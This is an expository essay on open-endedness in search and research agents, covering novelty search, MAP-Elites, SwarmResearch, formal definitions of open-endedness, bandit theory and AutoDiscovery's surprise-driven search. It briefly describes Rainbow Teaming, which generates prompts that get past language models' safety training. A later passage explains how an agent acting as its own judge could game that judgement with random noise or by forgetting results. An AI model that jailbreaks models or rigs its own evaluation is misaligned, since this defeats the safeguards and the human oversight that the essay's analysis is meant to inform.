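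Wiegand concludes that novelty search can converge instead of discovering new things indefinitely. His experiment is weak evidence for this because he measures packing by the largest distance between two archived points, while his definition concerns the smallest. A rise in the largest distance suggests the archive was still spreading. His theoretical point doesn't depend on the experiment, and it implies that novelty search in a small space will eventually run out of novelty.

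### Keeping the best candidate of each kind

Pure novelty search has no mechanism for improving on a good result. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) notes that novelty search can't exploit the rewards it finds. *Quality-diversity search* looks for many different candidates that are each good of their kind. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best candidate in each cell.

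The algorithm picks a stored candidate, changes it, and measures the new candidate's behaviour and score. The behaviour determines which cell the new candidate belongs in. The algorithm stores it there if the cell is empty, or replaces the existing candidate if the new one scores higher.

Suppose a company sorts its programs into cells by how much memory they use. Its fastest program takes 10 milliseconds and needs a lot of memory. A new program takes 14 milliseconds but needs very little. A search that keeps only the fastest program would discard the new one, while MAP-Elites would keep it if no other low-memory program were faster. A later change might then make it the fastest of all. Similarly, in a maze with a cell for each region, MAP-Elites would keep a robot that ends partway along the open route, even though robots at the wall finish closer to the exit.

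MAP-Elites still needs a score and a description, and the number of cells grows quickly as features are added. Ten features with ten levels each would give 10 billion cells. MAP-Elites can also lose a stepping stone that shares a cell with a better candidate. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) examines a related problem, in which several algorithms lose a novel candidate in one part of the space because of a small step in another. It proposes that a stronger candidate should lower the rank of weaker ones mainly when their behaviours are similar.

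In a grid of theories from 1855, one cell might hold the most accurate theory in which charges act on one another at a distance, and another the most accurate theory in which a field carries the forces. People could have drawn this distinction then, because Faraday had already suggested the idea of a field. Maxwell's theory could therefore have stayed in the grid without being more accurate than its rivals. But the grid would not have ranked it above the other theories it kept or given anyone a reason to build a radio transmitter.

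Language-model systems already use grids of this kind. AlphaEvolve selects candidates with MAP-Elites, according to *SWARMRESEARCH* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026). Raileanu's team built Rainbow Teaming, which generates varied prompts that get past a language model's safety training. According to Air Street Press, Rainbow Teaming uses a grid of risk categories and attack styles, and a prompt that worked in one cell can become the starting point for a prompt in another.

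### SwarmResearch

Virk and colleagues released SwarmResearch in July 2026 to deal with coding agents that settle on one approach and then spend hours on small edits. They attribute this to two features of the usual research loop. The agent's context (the text available to the model) holds a long record of work on one approach, which makes a fresh start less likely. The loop also keeps only one version of the program, so it discards a promising alternative that scores slightly lower.

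SwarmResearch uses a Shepherd Agent to direct many Search Agents. Each Search Agent works on its own branch, a separate version of the program that later agents can return to. Explorers start with a fresh context, either from the original program or from an earlier agent's version. Optimizers also receive the earlier agent's conversation and try to refine its work. Only the Shepherd sees summaries of every attempt. Virk and colleagues chose this arrangement because agents that share all their results tend to abandon their own ideas and copy the current leader.

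The paper compares SwarmResearch with CORAL, in which several agents share a memory, and EvoX, an evolutionary method. All three used Claude Opus 4.6 on 15 tasks in mathematics, computer systems and programming contests. SwarmResearch beat CORAL on ten tasks, tied on two and lost on three. The paper's text gives 13 wins over EvoX, but its listed scores show 12 wins, one tie and two losses.

These comparisons involve only one run per task, and some of the differences are tiny. SwarmResearch and CORAL could each spend $50 on a task, while EvoX spent $23.50 on average. On the Erdős overlap problem, SwarmResearch reached 0.381080, which is worse than TTT-Discover's 0.380876. On the five programming contests, SwarmResearch scored between 1,304 and 2,543, while the best humans scored about 3,500.

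Another experiment gives better evidence that the choice of starting points matters. An orchestrating model could choose which earlier version each new agent built on, but it could not suggest ideas. Over three runs per task, its choices beat the best of five fixed schedules on four of five tasks. The orchestrator was a stronger model than the agents, though, so a weaker orchestrator might not choose as well.

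In a longer case study, the researchers asked the system to speed up a language model without losing accuracy. The program used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. After many agents had refined other approaches, the 23rd agent went back to the original program and made it process several texts at once. The final program was 4.58 times as fast as ordinary decoding, compared with 2.26 for CORAL and 1.80 for a single agent in the usual loop. But its accuracy fell from 65.8% to 60.6%, mainly because more answers ran past a length limit.

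Existing software already processed several texts at once, so the agent had found a known method that the others missed. The system's ideas that seemed new to the researchers performed poorly. In one case, further tests did not support the model's claim that its change made the large model accept more of the draft. Virk and colleagues say that their design doesn't make the underlying model more creative.

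The Shepherd also needed careful instructions to keep the search varied. By default, it moved all its agents to the leading approach and told them which ideas to try. Separate branches preserve alternatives, but a model still has to decide which branches to develop further.

### Which results to keep

A stepping stone may have no useful score until another discovery makes it valuable. Hackaday's *Do You Know Oleg Losev* (2017) describes a Soviet inventor who built radios from crystals instead of vacuum tubes, decades before the transistor. The authorities saw little potential in his devices because they performed worse than the tubes of the day. A commenter on Air Street Press' article asks what a system should keep that it can't yet score.

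The simplest approach for digital results is to keep everything. If each of the 25,600 attempts in a TTT-Discover run took up 10 kilobytes, they would fill about 256 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. In *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018), a database records every behaviour the search finds, while a smaller archive determines where the search goes next.

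Novelty search may not need a complete archive of past behaviours. When Lehman and Stanley limited theirs to the 250 most recent entries, the search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. But *BR-NS* (2021) warns that a badly chosen limit can cause a search to cycle through behaviours it has already found. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) argues that the archive helps mainly by correcting biases in where the search goes, and that it can also help a search return to earlier areas, which is often desirable.

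Reconsidering old results takes much more work than storing them. A thousand results can form 499,500 pairs, and testing every pair would be impractical if each test took an hour. A system could regularly reconsider one result from each cell of a grid, plus a random sample in case the grid leaves out something important. It should also keep the raw data and code behind each result, because a later researcher may want to measure something that the original description ignored. Deciding what to store is harder for laboratory samples, which take up space and decay.

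Even a stored result needs a reader who can see its importance. The botanists who drew attention to Mendel's paper in 1900 had been doing similar experiments of their own.

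## Open-endedness as endless learnable novelty

Novelty search can keep finding new behaviours from which nobody learns anything. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a stricter property. A system produces a sequence of *artifacts*, such as papers, programs or game strategies, and an observer tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. The system is *open-ended* to that observer if the artifacts are both novel and learnable.

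Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's *loss*, which measures how badly they predict artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The two conditions are:

- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- **Learnability:** for every *T* and every *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning at any moment, there would always be harder-to-predict artifacts still to come. Learnability means that seeing more of the history makes every later artifact easier to predict.

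Suppose a student has read the first *t* papers from a laboratory, and their loss when predicting paper *T* is *T* − *t*. After ten papers, the loss is 2 on the 12th paper and 10 on the 20th, so later papers are harder to predict. After the student reads eight more, the loss on the 20th falls to 2. Hughes and colleagues use a similar example, in which a student who knows only Newton's mechanics finds Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder.

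The learnability condition is strict because every artifact must help predict every later one. A physics laboratory that published a single irrelevant paper on beetles would fail it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version, which requires only that a longer history is likely to lower the loss.

### The noisy television

A television showing random noise is a standard hard case for definitions like this, because it stays unpredictable forever but has nothing to teach. It causes problems for agents that are rewarded whenever their predictions are wrong. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this in a simulated maze with nine rooms. Without a television, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents also rewarded for prediction errors typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television that the agent could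 switch to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

Hughes and colleagues' definition excludes the noisy television. Suppose the screen shows a random digit every second. An observer who at first expects too many 7s can learn that all ten digits are equally common. After that, a digit an hour from now is no harder to predict than the next one, so the novelty condition fails.

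Now suppose someone keeps switching the television to new channels, each with its own random pattern. Every switch may bring something new, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so this television isn't learnable. Strictly speaking, it may not be novel either, because the tenth channel from now is on average no harder to predict than the next one.

Some kinds of noise pass both tests. Suppose the television shows a single number, and a coin toss moves it up or down by 1 every second. The best forecast of any later number is the current one. For an observer who watches until time *t*, the expected squared error at time *T* is *T* − *t*, the same as the student's loss. The error grows with *T* and shrinks as *t* increases, so the television is open-ended by the definition, even though the observer learns only the number's current value.

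*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) deals with noise by estimating how much of the agent's prediction error will remain after training and rewarding only the rest. In a small simulated world with both learnable and random events, this produced a more accurate model than rewarding the whole error. The estimate depends on the learner, since an event that a small network can never predict counts as noise for it even if a larger network could learn it.

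### AlphaGo and a weaker definition

Hughes and colleagues' main positive example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The artifacts are the successive strategies it develops during training. These strategies surprise expert players, who can improve their own play by studying them. Later strategies still beat players who have studied the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues argue this from published results and did not measure how well people predict the program's moves.

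AlphaGo would stop surprising people if it reached the best possible play, so Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time. Another of their examples is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. Its new abilities started to level off after about a month of training. An open-ended system can also have large gaps in its skill. Other researchers found strategies that amateurs could learn and that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

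*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) gives a weaker definition, in which a process is open-ended to an observer if, after any time *t*, it will eventually produce an item that the observer considers new. Such a process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct items.

Counting upwards from 1 meets this condition if the observer considers each number new. Hughes and colleagues' definition excludes counting, at least for an observer who can predict every later number. Sigaud and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest two remedies. One is for observers to demand that new items be "substantially new" or "interestingly new". The other is to require the process to produce new spaces of goals as well as new goals. They add that the new spaces could also be trivial, so the second remedy would need further conditions.

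### Choosing what the observer predicts

Neither definition specifies what makes a result interesting. Hughes and colleagues leave this to the loss function, so the interesting features of an artifact are the ones the observer tries to predict. For example, a research student ignores a paper's font but studies its method.

People who want to use open-endedness as an objective therefore still have to specify what they value, through their choice of loss. If a journal reprinted the same finding every month with increasingly elaborate page decorations, each based on the last, an observer who predicted every mark on the page could find the journal open-ended. An observer who predicted only the findings would see nothing new after the first issue. The two conditions give no reason to prefer the second observer.

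Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, someone could ignore the system's artifacts, invent others and call the system open-ended. But a loss fixed in advance may leave out something that turns out to matter. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to choose the dimensions of analysis beforehand, while open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate. An observer who predicted only how well the Sussex circuits oscillated would have missed that one of them was a radio receiver.

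Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, call a related difficulty the *verifier gap*. Part of the value of a new concept, such as the gene, lies in questions that people can't ask until they have it, whereas some other results, such as a drug that needs years of trials, are merely slow to check. A broader loss, such as one that covers the full text of every paper, would capture a new concept when it appeared, but also irrelevant details such as fonts and decorations.

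The definition does only moderately well on Maxwell's theory. A physicist who predicted the content of new papers would have found Maxwell's 1865 paper surprising, but less so after reading Faraday. Thomson's theory of vortex atoms could have surprised the same physicist in much the same way, since it built on earlier work on fluids. Both theories were novel and learnable, and the definition has no further condition to distinguish them, although only Maxwell's led to radio.

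### Whether observers would agree

Hughes and colleagues suggest that reasonable observers might eventually agree about which systems are open-ended, if the observers' predictions approach those of Solomonoff induction. This ideal method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that the method's predictions converge on every sequence a computer can generate, although no computer can carry it out exactly.

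Ideal observers might agree with one another, but they would find far fewer systems open-ended than people do. An ideal observer would eventually predict the output of any fixed program without random inputs almost perfectly, so the program could offer it only a vanishing amount of novelty. People keep finding surprises in mathematics because they can't work out all the consequences of what they already know.

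Real observers also differ in what they can learn. An expert who knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in AlphaZero, while an average player would soon be unable to learn from it. Memory also limits what an observer can learn. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles until their memory is full. If they then forget what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule becomes harder to understand, and having read more articles no longer helps.

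### When a system outgrows people

If an AI system's results become too difficult for people to learn from, it stops being open-ended to them, even if every result is correct. For example, if the system produced a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that mathematicians couldn't learn from, reading it would not help them predict the next such proof. The system would then fail the learnability condition with people as observers.

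This is an advantage if people want understanding, because a system that explained its proofs would do better than one that only produced them. Hughes and colleagues also think people need to understand what a system makes to oversee it. They suggest research on interpreting such systems, or designing them to teach their observers. But the condition could exclude useful work, such as a new drug that cures people even if studying it doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

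The definition also allows a system to be its own observer. AlphaGo trains by playing against itself, so it learns from its own new strategies. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a person who has a series of sudden insights, each of which helps with the next. When a system uses its own judgements to decide what to produce, they call the internal judge a *proxy observer* because it stands in for people outside the system.

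A proxy observer would let a research agent judge thousands of results without asking anyone. But an agent that controls both the results and the judge could easily score well by generating endless sequences like the coin-toss television's, or by forgetting an old result and rediscovering it. Forgetting should violate learnability, but the agent would detect the violation only if it kept testing itself on old material. An agent with a much larger memory than people have might also keep finding its own work open-ended long after they had stopped learning from it. Hughes and colleagues say that human observers should take priority for safety.

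### Information that improves performance

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. Hughes and colleagues could answer that an observer may choose a loss based on ability, as they do when they judge AlphaGo's strategies by who wins, but their definition doesn't require such a loss.

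Zhu and Van Roy replace the observer with a reward. They study *bandit problems*, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average payoffs and receives a reward each time. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment, *A* for the agent's action and *r*(θ, *A*) for the average payoff of that action. The *bit-equivalent* of an expected reward ρ is

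*B*(ρ) = the minimum of *I*(θ; *A*) over all ways of choosing *A* such that E[*r*(θ, *A*)] ≥ ρ

(strictly, the greatest lower bound, since a minimum may not exist). *I*(θ; *A*) is the *mutual information* between θ and *A*, which measures how much the choice of action depends on the facts. *B*(ρ) is therefore the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn ρ on average.

Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize worth 1 and the other is empty. Picking a box at random earns 0.5 on average, so *B*(0.5) is 0. Earning 1 every time requires knowing which box has the prize, which is one bit of information. Following a tip that is right three times out of four earns 0.75 on average, and the tip carries only about 0.19 bits.

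An environment is open-ended, in this sense, if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards over the first *T* rounds grow at least in proportion to *T*. To do this, the agent has to keep earning rewards that require more and more information. Zhu and Van Roy prove that several standard bandit problems aren't open-ended.

| Bandit problem | Why it isn't open-ended |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of actions | Naming the best of *N* actions takes at most log₂ *N* bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 actions |
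| A fixed number of features that determine the payoffs, with normally distributed noise | Each repeated measurement adds less, so information grows only with the logarithm of time |
| Payoffs that vary over a bounded range of actions, under standard smoothness assumptions | The details still to be learned have less and less effect on the payoffs |
| Infinitely many unrelated actions | After a million rounds the agent has tried at most a million actions, and naming the best takes about 20 bits; after two million, it takes 21 |

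The amount an agent learns can be a poor guide to how much it needs to know. If an agent has two actions whose payoffs are arbitrary decimals observed without noise, trying one action once reveals infinitely many digits, but the agent needs at most one bit to choose the better action.

### A bandit that always has more to learn

Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example is the *insatiable linear bandit*, which has an endless list of features. In each round, the agent can select any finite set of them, and the reward is the sum of their values plus noise. Each feature has a fixed but unknown value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so most features lower the reward and a few raise it.

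Selecting an untested feature therefore costs 1 on average. But if the agent knows a feature's value θᵢ before choosing, it can select the feature when the value is positive and leave it out otherwise. The feature is then worth

E[max(θᵢ, 0)] = φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083

per round, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−1) is the area under it to the left of −1. About 16% of features have positive values, and those average about 0.53. If there were no noise, a single test would reveal a feature's value, and the average cost of 1 would pay for itself after about 12 further rounds.

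An agent that knows 100 features can earn a reward of about 8.3 per round, and one that knows 1,000 can earn about 83. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information, or about 2.9 bits, so earning 8.3 per round requires at least 24 bits. An agent can earn that much by knowing which of 100 features are positive, which takes about 63 bits. The reward has no ceiling, and the required information grows roughly in proportion to it.

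*Thompson sampling*, a standard method for bandits, fails here. In each round, it draws one random guess about all the unknown values, based on what the agent has learned so far, and takes the action that would be best if the guess were right. This normally lets the agent try uncertain actions. But each untested feature has a 16% chance of looking good in the guess, and there are infinitely many of them, so the method would select infinitely many at once, which the rules don't allow. Restricting it to the first 1,000 features doesn't solve the problem. If none has been tested, it selects about 159 of them and loses about 159 on average. The expected loss grows without limit as the list gets longer.

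A permanent limit of *M* features avoids these enormous losses but also stops progress. There are only 2^*M* possible selections, so the agent can never use more than *M* bits.

Zhu and Van Roy's solution, *truncated Thompson sampling*, raises the limit gradually. It divides time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Within each period, it runs Thompson sampling on a fixed number of features, set to a small fraction of the number of rounds, so the number of features about doubles from one period to the next. If the fraction is small enough, the agent has time to learn about the new features and use them to earn reward before the limit rises again. The reward per round then grows roughly in proportion to time, and so does the information required to earn it. Zhu and Van Roy also prove that no agent can improve on this growth rate by more than a constant factor.

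With the constants in Zhu and Van Roy's proof, the algorithm adds only about one feature every 18,000 rounds. A faster schedule might work, but the proof doesn't establish that. They describe the algorithm as a sanity check on the idea that an agent should keep expanding what it tries to learn.

### What follows for research agents

In the insatiable bandit, the rule for calculating the reward never changes, yet an agent can keep improving only by continuing to learn. A fixed objective is therefore compatible with endless learning, at least in some environments. The agent doesn't need a separate reward for novelty, because testing new features eventually gains it more reward than it gives up.

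Zhu and Van Roy also consider a version in which the reward always lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the total value of the selected features rises. Getting within 0.01 of the maximum requires at least 11 bits, and getting within 0.001 requires at least 18. An agent soon reaches a point where further learning makes almost no practical difference. This version is still open-ended because the bit-equivalent measures how much an agent must know to improve, and a tiny improvement can require a great deal of knowledge.

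The two definitions can also disagree about the same agent. Suppose an observer tries to predict the values of the new features the agent tests. The values are independent draws from one distribution, so to this observer they are like the random images on a noisy television. The agent still benefits from them because a feature keeps its value and the agent can select it again, whereas a random image is of no further use. An observer who instead predicted which features the agent would select might well find its growing selections novel and learnable.

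Endless learning of this kind is much simpler than research. The designers give the agent the list of features, the reward and the schedule for expanding its search. The features are all of the same kind, so the agent never needs a new concept, and learning one feature doesn't make later ones easier to understand.

Zhu and Van Roy's definition applies only to bandits, and they say the next step is to extend it to environments that change over time. In a bandit, the same actions are available in every round, whatever the agent has done before. Research often makes new actions possible, as when the vacuum tube let engineers build electronic computers.

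## Surprise, information gain and learning progress

In the insatiable bandit, the agent learned new facts because knowing them later earned it reward. Designers can also reward the learning itself, so that an experiment scores well if it changes what the agent knows. Researchers have defined this reward in several ways, and the definitions can rank the same experiments very differently.

### Four measures of a change in knowledge

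The simplest measure is *prediction error*. If the agent gave probability *p(o)* to the observation *o* that it then made, its reward is

*r* = −log₂ *p(o)*

A surprise reward can be measured as the negative base-2 logarithm of an observation's probability, so an observation with a probability of 1/2 earns 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/8 earns 3 bits. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early work on artificial curiosity used rewards of this kind. These rewards have a well-known weakness called the noisy television problem, in which an agent keeps earning reward by watching random static because it can never learn to predict it.

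In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by its *expected information gain*. Let θ stand for the unknown facts and *a* for an experiment:

*G(a)* = E[*D*(*p*(θ | *o*, *a*) ‖ *p*(θ))]

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's beliefs before the experiment to its beliefs after it, and the average is over all outcomes the agent thinks possible. *G(a)* equals the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about θ.

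Suppose a doctor in 1854 thinks that bad air and contaminated water are equally likely to cause cholera. Both explanations predict more deaths on low ground, so another map of deaths by elevation has an expected gain of zero. The doctor could instead compare houses on the same streets that buy water from different companies. If a large difference in deaths has a probability of 0.9 under the water theory and 0.1 under the air theory, the expected gain is about 0.53 bits.

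*Learning progress* rewards improvement in the agent's predictions. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since around 1990, proposed it as a remedy for the attraction to noise. If *L* is the error of a model on a fixed set of observations, the reward is

*r* = *L*(old model) − *L*(new model)

An agent earns 10 percentage points when its error falls from 30% to 20%, and nothing if the error then stays at 20%.

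Schmidhuber later generalised this to *compression progress*. Let *C*(*m*, *h*) be the number of bits needed to store the agent's whole history *h* using model *m*, including the model itself and everything it fails to predict. The reward is

*r* = *C*(old model, *h*) − *C*(new model, *h*)

A theory that explains many observations with a few rules shortens the record, so finding one earns a reward. The table lists cases where the measures give different results.

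| Case | Prediction error | Information gain | Learning progress | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin that the agent knows is fair | 1 bit per toss | None | None | None |
| Reading a directory of random telephone numbers | High | High | None on the unread numbers | None |
| Training longer on old data, with success | None, since there is no new observation | None | Positive | Usually positive |
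| Heaviside's reduction of Maxwell's equations to four | None | None | None | Positive |

Compression progress does best on the Maxwell test. By the early 1860s, the speed physicists calculated from electrical measurements was within about 1% of the measured speed of light. A theory that derives one number from the other saves six or seven bits, because only one of them has to be recorded. Thomson's vortex atoms offered no comparable saving. But Maxwell's extra term might take more than seven bits to write down, so his theory would clearly shorten the record overall only if it also replaced separate laws of light. Hendrik Lorentz didn't derive the laws of reflection and refraction from it until 1875.

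Information gain does better on the other half of the test, giving someone a reason to try to produce the waves. An agent that considered Maxwell's theory and its rivals equally likely could expect to learn up to one bit from an experiment like Hertz's, but it would need to have thought of the theory first.

Learning progress has a practical weakness in research, where years can pass before predictions improve. An agent that measured its progress every month would have abandoned Sun-centred astronomy long before Kepler made it more accurate.

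These measures also need something that learns. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that most language-model agents sample from a fixed model, since their weights don't change while they work. Trying more candidates or adding text to the context changes what such an agent does but not the function that makes its predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, updates those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions for what it expects to learn from them, and keeps the improvement beyond the current context. Predictions about the model's own output, which some "curiosity" bonuses use, don't count. The part that learns can sit outside the language model, for example in a stored set of hypotheses.

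Engineers often combine information gain with an ordinary score. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a system that learns to predict a candidate's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction, then balances expected value against the information it would gain from a test. The paper excludes research whose objective nobody can yet specify.

### Ideal knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter worked out in 2013 what an agent would do if it maximised information gain with unlimited computing power. Their *knowledge-seeking agent* applies a form of Solomonoff induction to every environment that a computer could simulate, including random ones, and follows the plan with the highest expected information gain.

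They proved that this agent eventually learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. It doesn't treat noise as information, and it avoids inescapable traps, since a trapped agent has little left to learn. An earlier agent that Orseau designed for worlds without randomness was rewarded for improbable observations, so in a world with a coin it would keep tossing the coin.

No computer can run the ideal agent, but it shows what the objective would lead to without computing limits. If the agent considers eight possible worlds equally likely, it can gain at most 3 bits, and once it knows which world it is in, further experiments give it no more information. All bits count equally, so the agent gains as much from settling a yes-or-no question about gravity as from learning whether a jar holds an even number of grains of sand. Each gives it 1 bit if it considered both answers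 equally likely. The objective also gives the agent no reason to avoid an informative experiment that hurts people.

### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

An agent calculates expected information gain before an experiment, as an average over the possible outcomes. *Bayesian surprise* is the corresponding quantity for the outcome that occurred, calculated afterwards. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian surprise to direct a research agent that receives a dataset but no question. Language models propose an experiment and a hypothesis about its outcome, write and run the analysis, and check the result. In the paper's example, the data concern hurricanes, and one hypothesis is that the femininity of a hurricane's name predicts how much property the hurricane damages.

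To measure what the model believes, AutoDiscovery asks it *n* times whether the hypothesis is true. The fraction of "true" answers gives a rough estimate of its belief. AutoDiscovery represents this belief as a Beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. The mean of Beta(*a*, *b*) is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and larger values of *a* and *b* make the distribution narrower. If *k* answers are "true" before the experiment, the prior is

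Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*)

AutoDiscovery then shows the model the results and asks *n* more times. If *k′* of these answers are "true", the posterior is

Beta(1 + *k* + *k′*, 1 + (*n* − *k*) + (*n* − *k′*))

Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the experiment. The prior is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. After the experiment, it answers "true" only 1 time out of 10, so the posterior is Beta(10, 12), with a mean of about 0.45. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior is about 2.4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

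AutoDiscovery combines the two sets of answers because the model's answers tend to lose the influence of its prior when new evidence is in the prompt. In a test using the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan, GPT-4o's initial belief was 0.96. Its belief fell to 0.51 when the researchers gave it 25 supporting and 25 contradicting statements. Explicitly combining the two sets of answers gave 0.74.

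The size of the surprise depends partly on how many questions AutoDiscovery asks each time. With 100 questions each time and the same proportions of answers, the posterior would be Beta(91, 111) and the surprise would be almost 26 nats for the same experiment. This didn't distort the original search, because AutoDiscovery used only a yes-or-no reward. A hypothesis counted as a surprise, or "surprisal", and was rewarded only if the mean belief crossed 0.5, as it does in the example above.

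That rule can favour small changes over large ones. With 10 questions, going from 6 "true" answers to 3 moves the mean from 0.58 to 0.45 and counts as a surprise, although the divergence is only 0.5 nats. Going from 10 to 1 moves the mean from 0.92 to 0.55 and produces a divergence of 4.7 nats, but receives no reward. In a February 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the divergence with the change in mean belief, made the reward continuous, and replaced the true-or-false answers with five levels of confidence.

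### Searching for surprises

AutoDiscovery uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each node in the tree is a hypothesis, and its children are hypotheses that the model proposes after seeing the results on the path that led there. To choose where to continue, the search scores each node *H* by

*S(H)*/*N(H)* + *C*·√(2 log *N*(parent)/*N(H)*)

where *S(H)* is the number of surprises found at the node and below it, *N(H)* is the number of visits to that part of the tree, and *C* sets the weight of exploration. Suppose *C* is 1 and the parent has had 40 visits. A branch with 10 surprises in 20 visits scores about 1.1, while one with 2 surprises in 5 visits scores about 1.6. The search picks the second branch because it has explored it much less. A node can gain more children only as its visits increase, which spreads the early search over several branches.

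Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science. Each run could test 500 hypotheses. GPT-4o acted as both the research agent and the judge of surprise, answering 30 times before each experiment and 30 times after it. The alternatives were:

- independent sampling, with no knowledge of earlier results
- a single chain of hypotheses that used up to 100 earlier results
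- a greedy tree search, which always continued from the best node
- a beam search, which kept the eight best nodes at each level

AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprises than these methods and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, it did no better than greedy search, possibly because that model proposed fewer duplicates. The advantage of tree search therefore depends on the model as well as the objective.

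Agarwal and colleagues tested whether hypotheses that surprised the model would also surprise people. They pooled 1,620 such hypotheses from runs on four datasets with four different rewards, and three people rated each one. Of the hypotheses found with Bayesian surprise as the reward, 67% also counted as surprising to people (95% confidence interval 63–71%). The figure was 11% when the reward was the model's direct answer about whether a hypothesis was surprising, 15% when it was interestingness and 21% when it was usefulness.

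The raters were online participants with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject, although the paper calls them domain experts. Many had little familiarity with the dataset they judged. The median time for a survey of 20 hypotheses was 20 minutes, or a minute each. The 67% agreement figure is uncertain, because the paper reports 64%, 66% and 62% for raters with low, medium and high familiarity, and no average of these can be 67%. The gap between Bayesian surprise and the alternatives is much larger than this discrepancy.

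Rewarding surprise did not make the hypotheses more interesting to people. Their average interest rating was between 0.73 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1 whichever reward guided the search, and their usefulness ratings were also almost identical.

### Ignorance, errors and oddities

Whether a result is surprising depends on the model's prior beliefs as well as the data. For a model with no information about hurricanes, the finding that stronger winds cause more damage might count as a surprise. Such a model could score more surprises than a better-informed one on the same data. o4-mini found slightly more surprises than GPT-4o, but we can't tell from the count alone whether it explored better or started with less accurate beliefs.

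Errors are especially likely to produce surprises. Suppose the model assigns low probability to 500 hypotheses, only 10 of which are true. A statistical test that detects 80% of real effects and wrongly supports 5% of false hypotheses will support 8 true hypotheses and about 25 false ones. About three-quarters of the surprising discoveries will be wrong, even if all the code works. The hurricane example is similar. A 2014 study reported that hurricanes with feminine names killed more people, but Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson showed in 2020 that only a small minority of reasonable ways to analyse the data supported the claim.

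A small dataset can also cause the opposite error, failing to support a true hypothesis because it has too few observations. This matters because most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were cases where the model stopped believing a hypothesis.

Coding errors seem to be less common. Two annotators checked 175 experiments from one run and judged about 98% of the implementations faithful to the plan. But both annotators had co-written the paper, and a 2% error rate means about 10 faulty experiments in a run of 500. If the errors produced strange results, the faulty experiments would make up more than 2% of the surprises.

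Trivial oddities are easy to find too. Agarwal and colleagues built a simple program that tried up to a million subsets of a dataset and ran standard analyses such as correlations. In less than ten minutes, it found an average of 109 results that surprised the model, not counting duplicates.

A result counted as a surprise may also have been predictable from what the system had already found. AutoDiscovery measures the model's prior belief in each hypothesis without showing it earlier findings from the run. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) instead measured the prior after showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings. They counted a surprise when mean belief changed by at least 0.3. In runs of 200 experiments, the average number of surprises had a net fall of about 37%, from 85 to 53. Showing the earlier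 findings removed about half of the original surprises but also created some new ones by misleading the model.

Experts in neuroscience and social science gave some support to this correction. They reviewed 76 hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising and agreed that earlier findings would have been informative for 21 of them. That share is lower than the model's estimate, though the experts judged different datasets.

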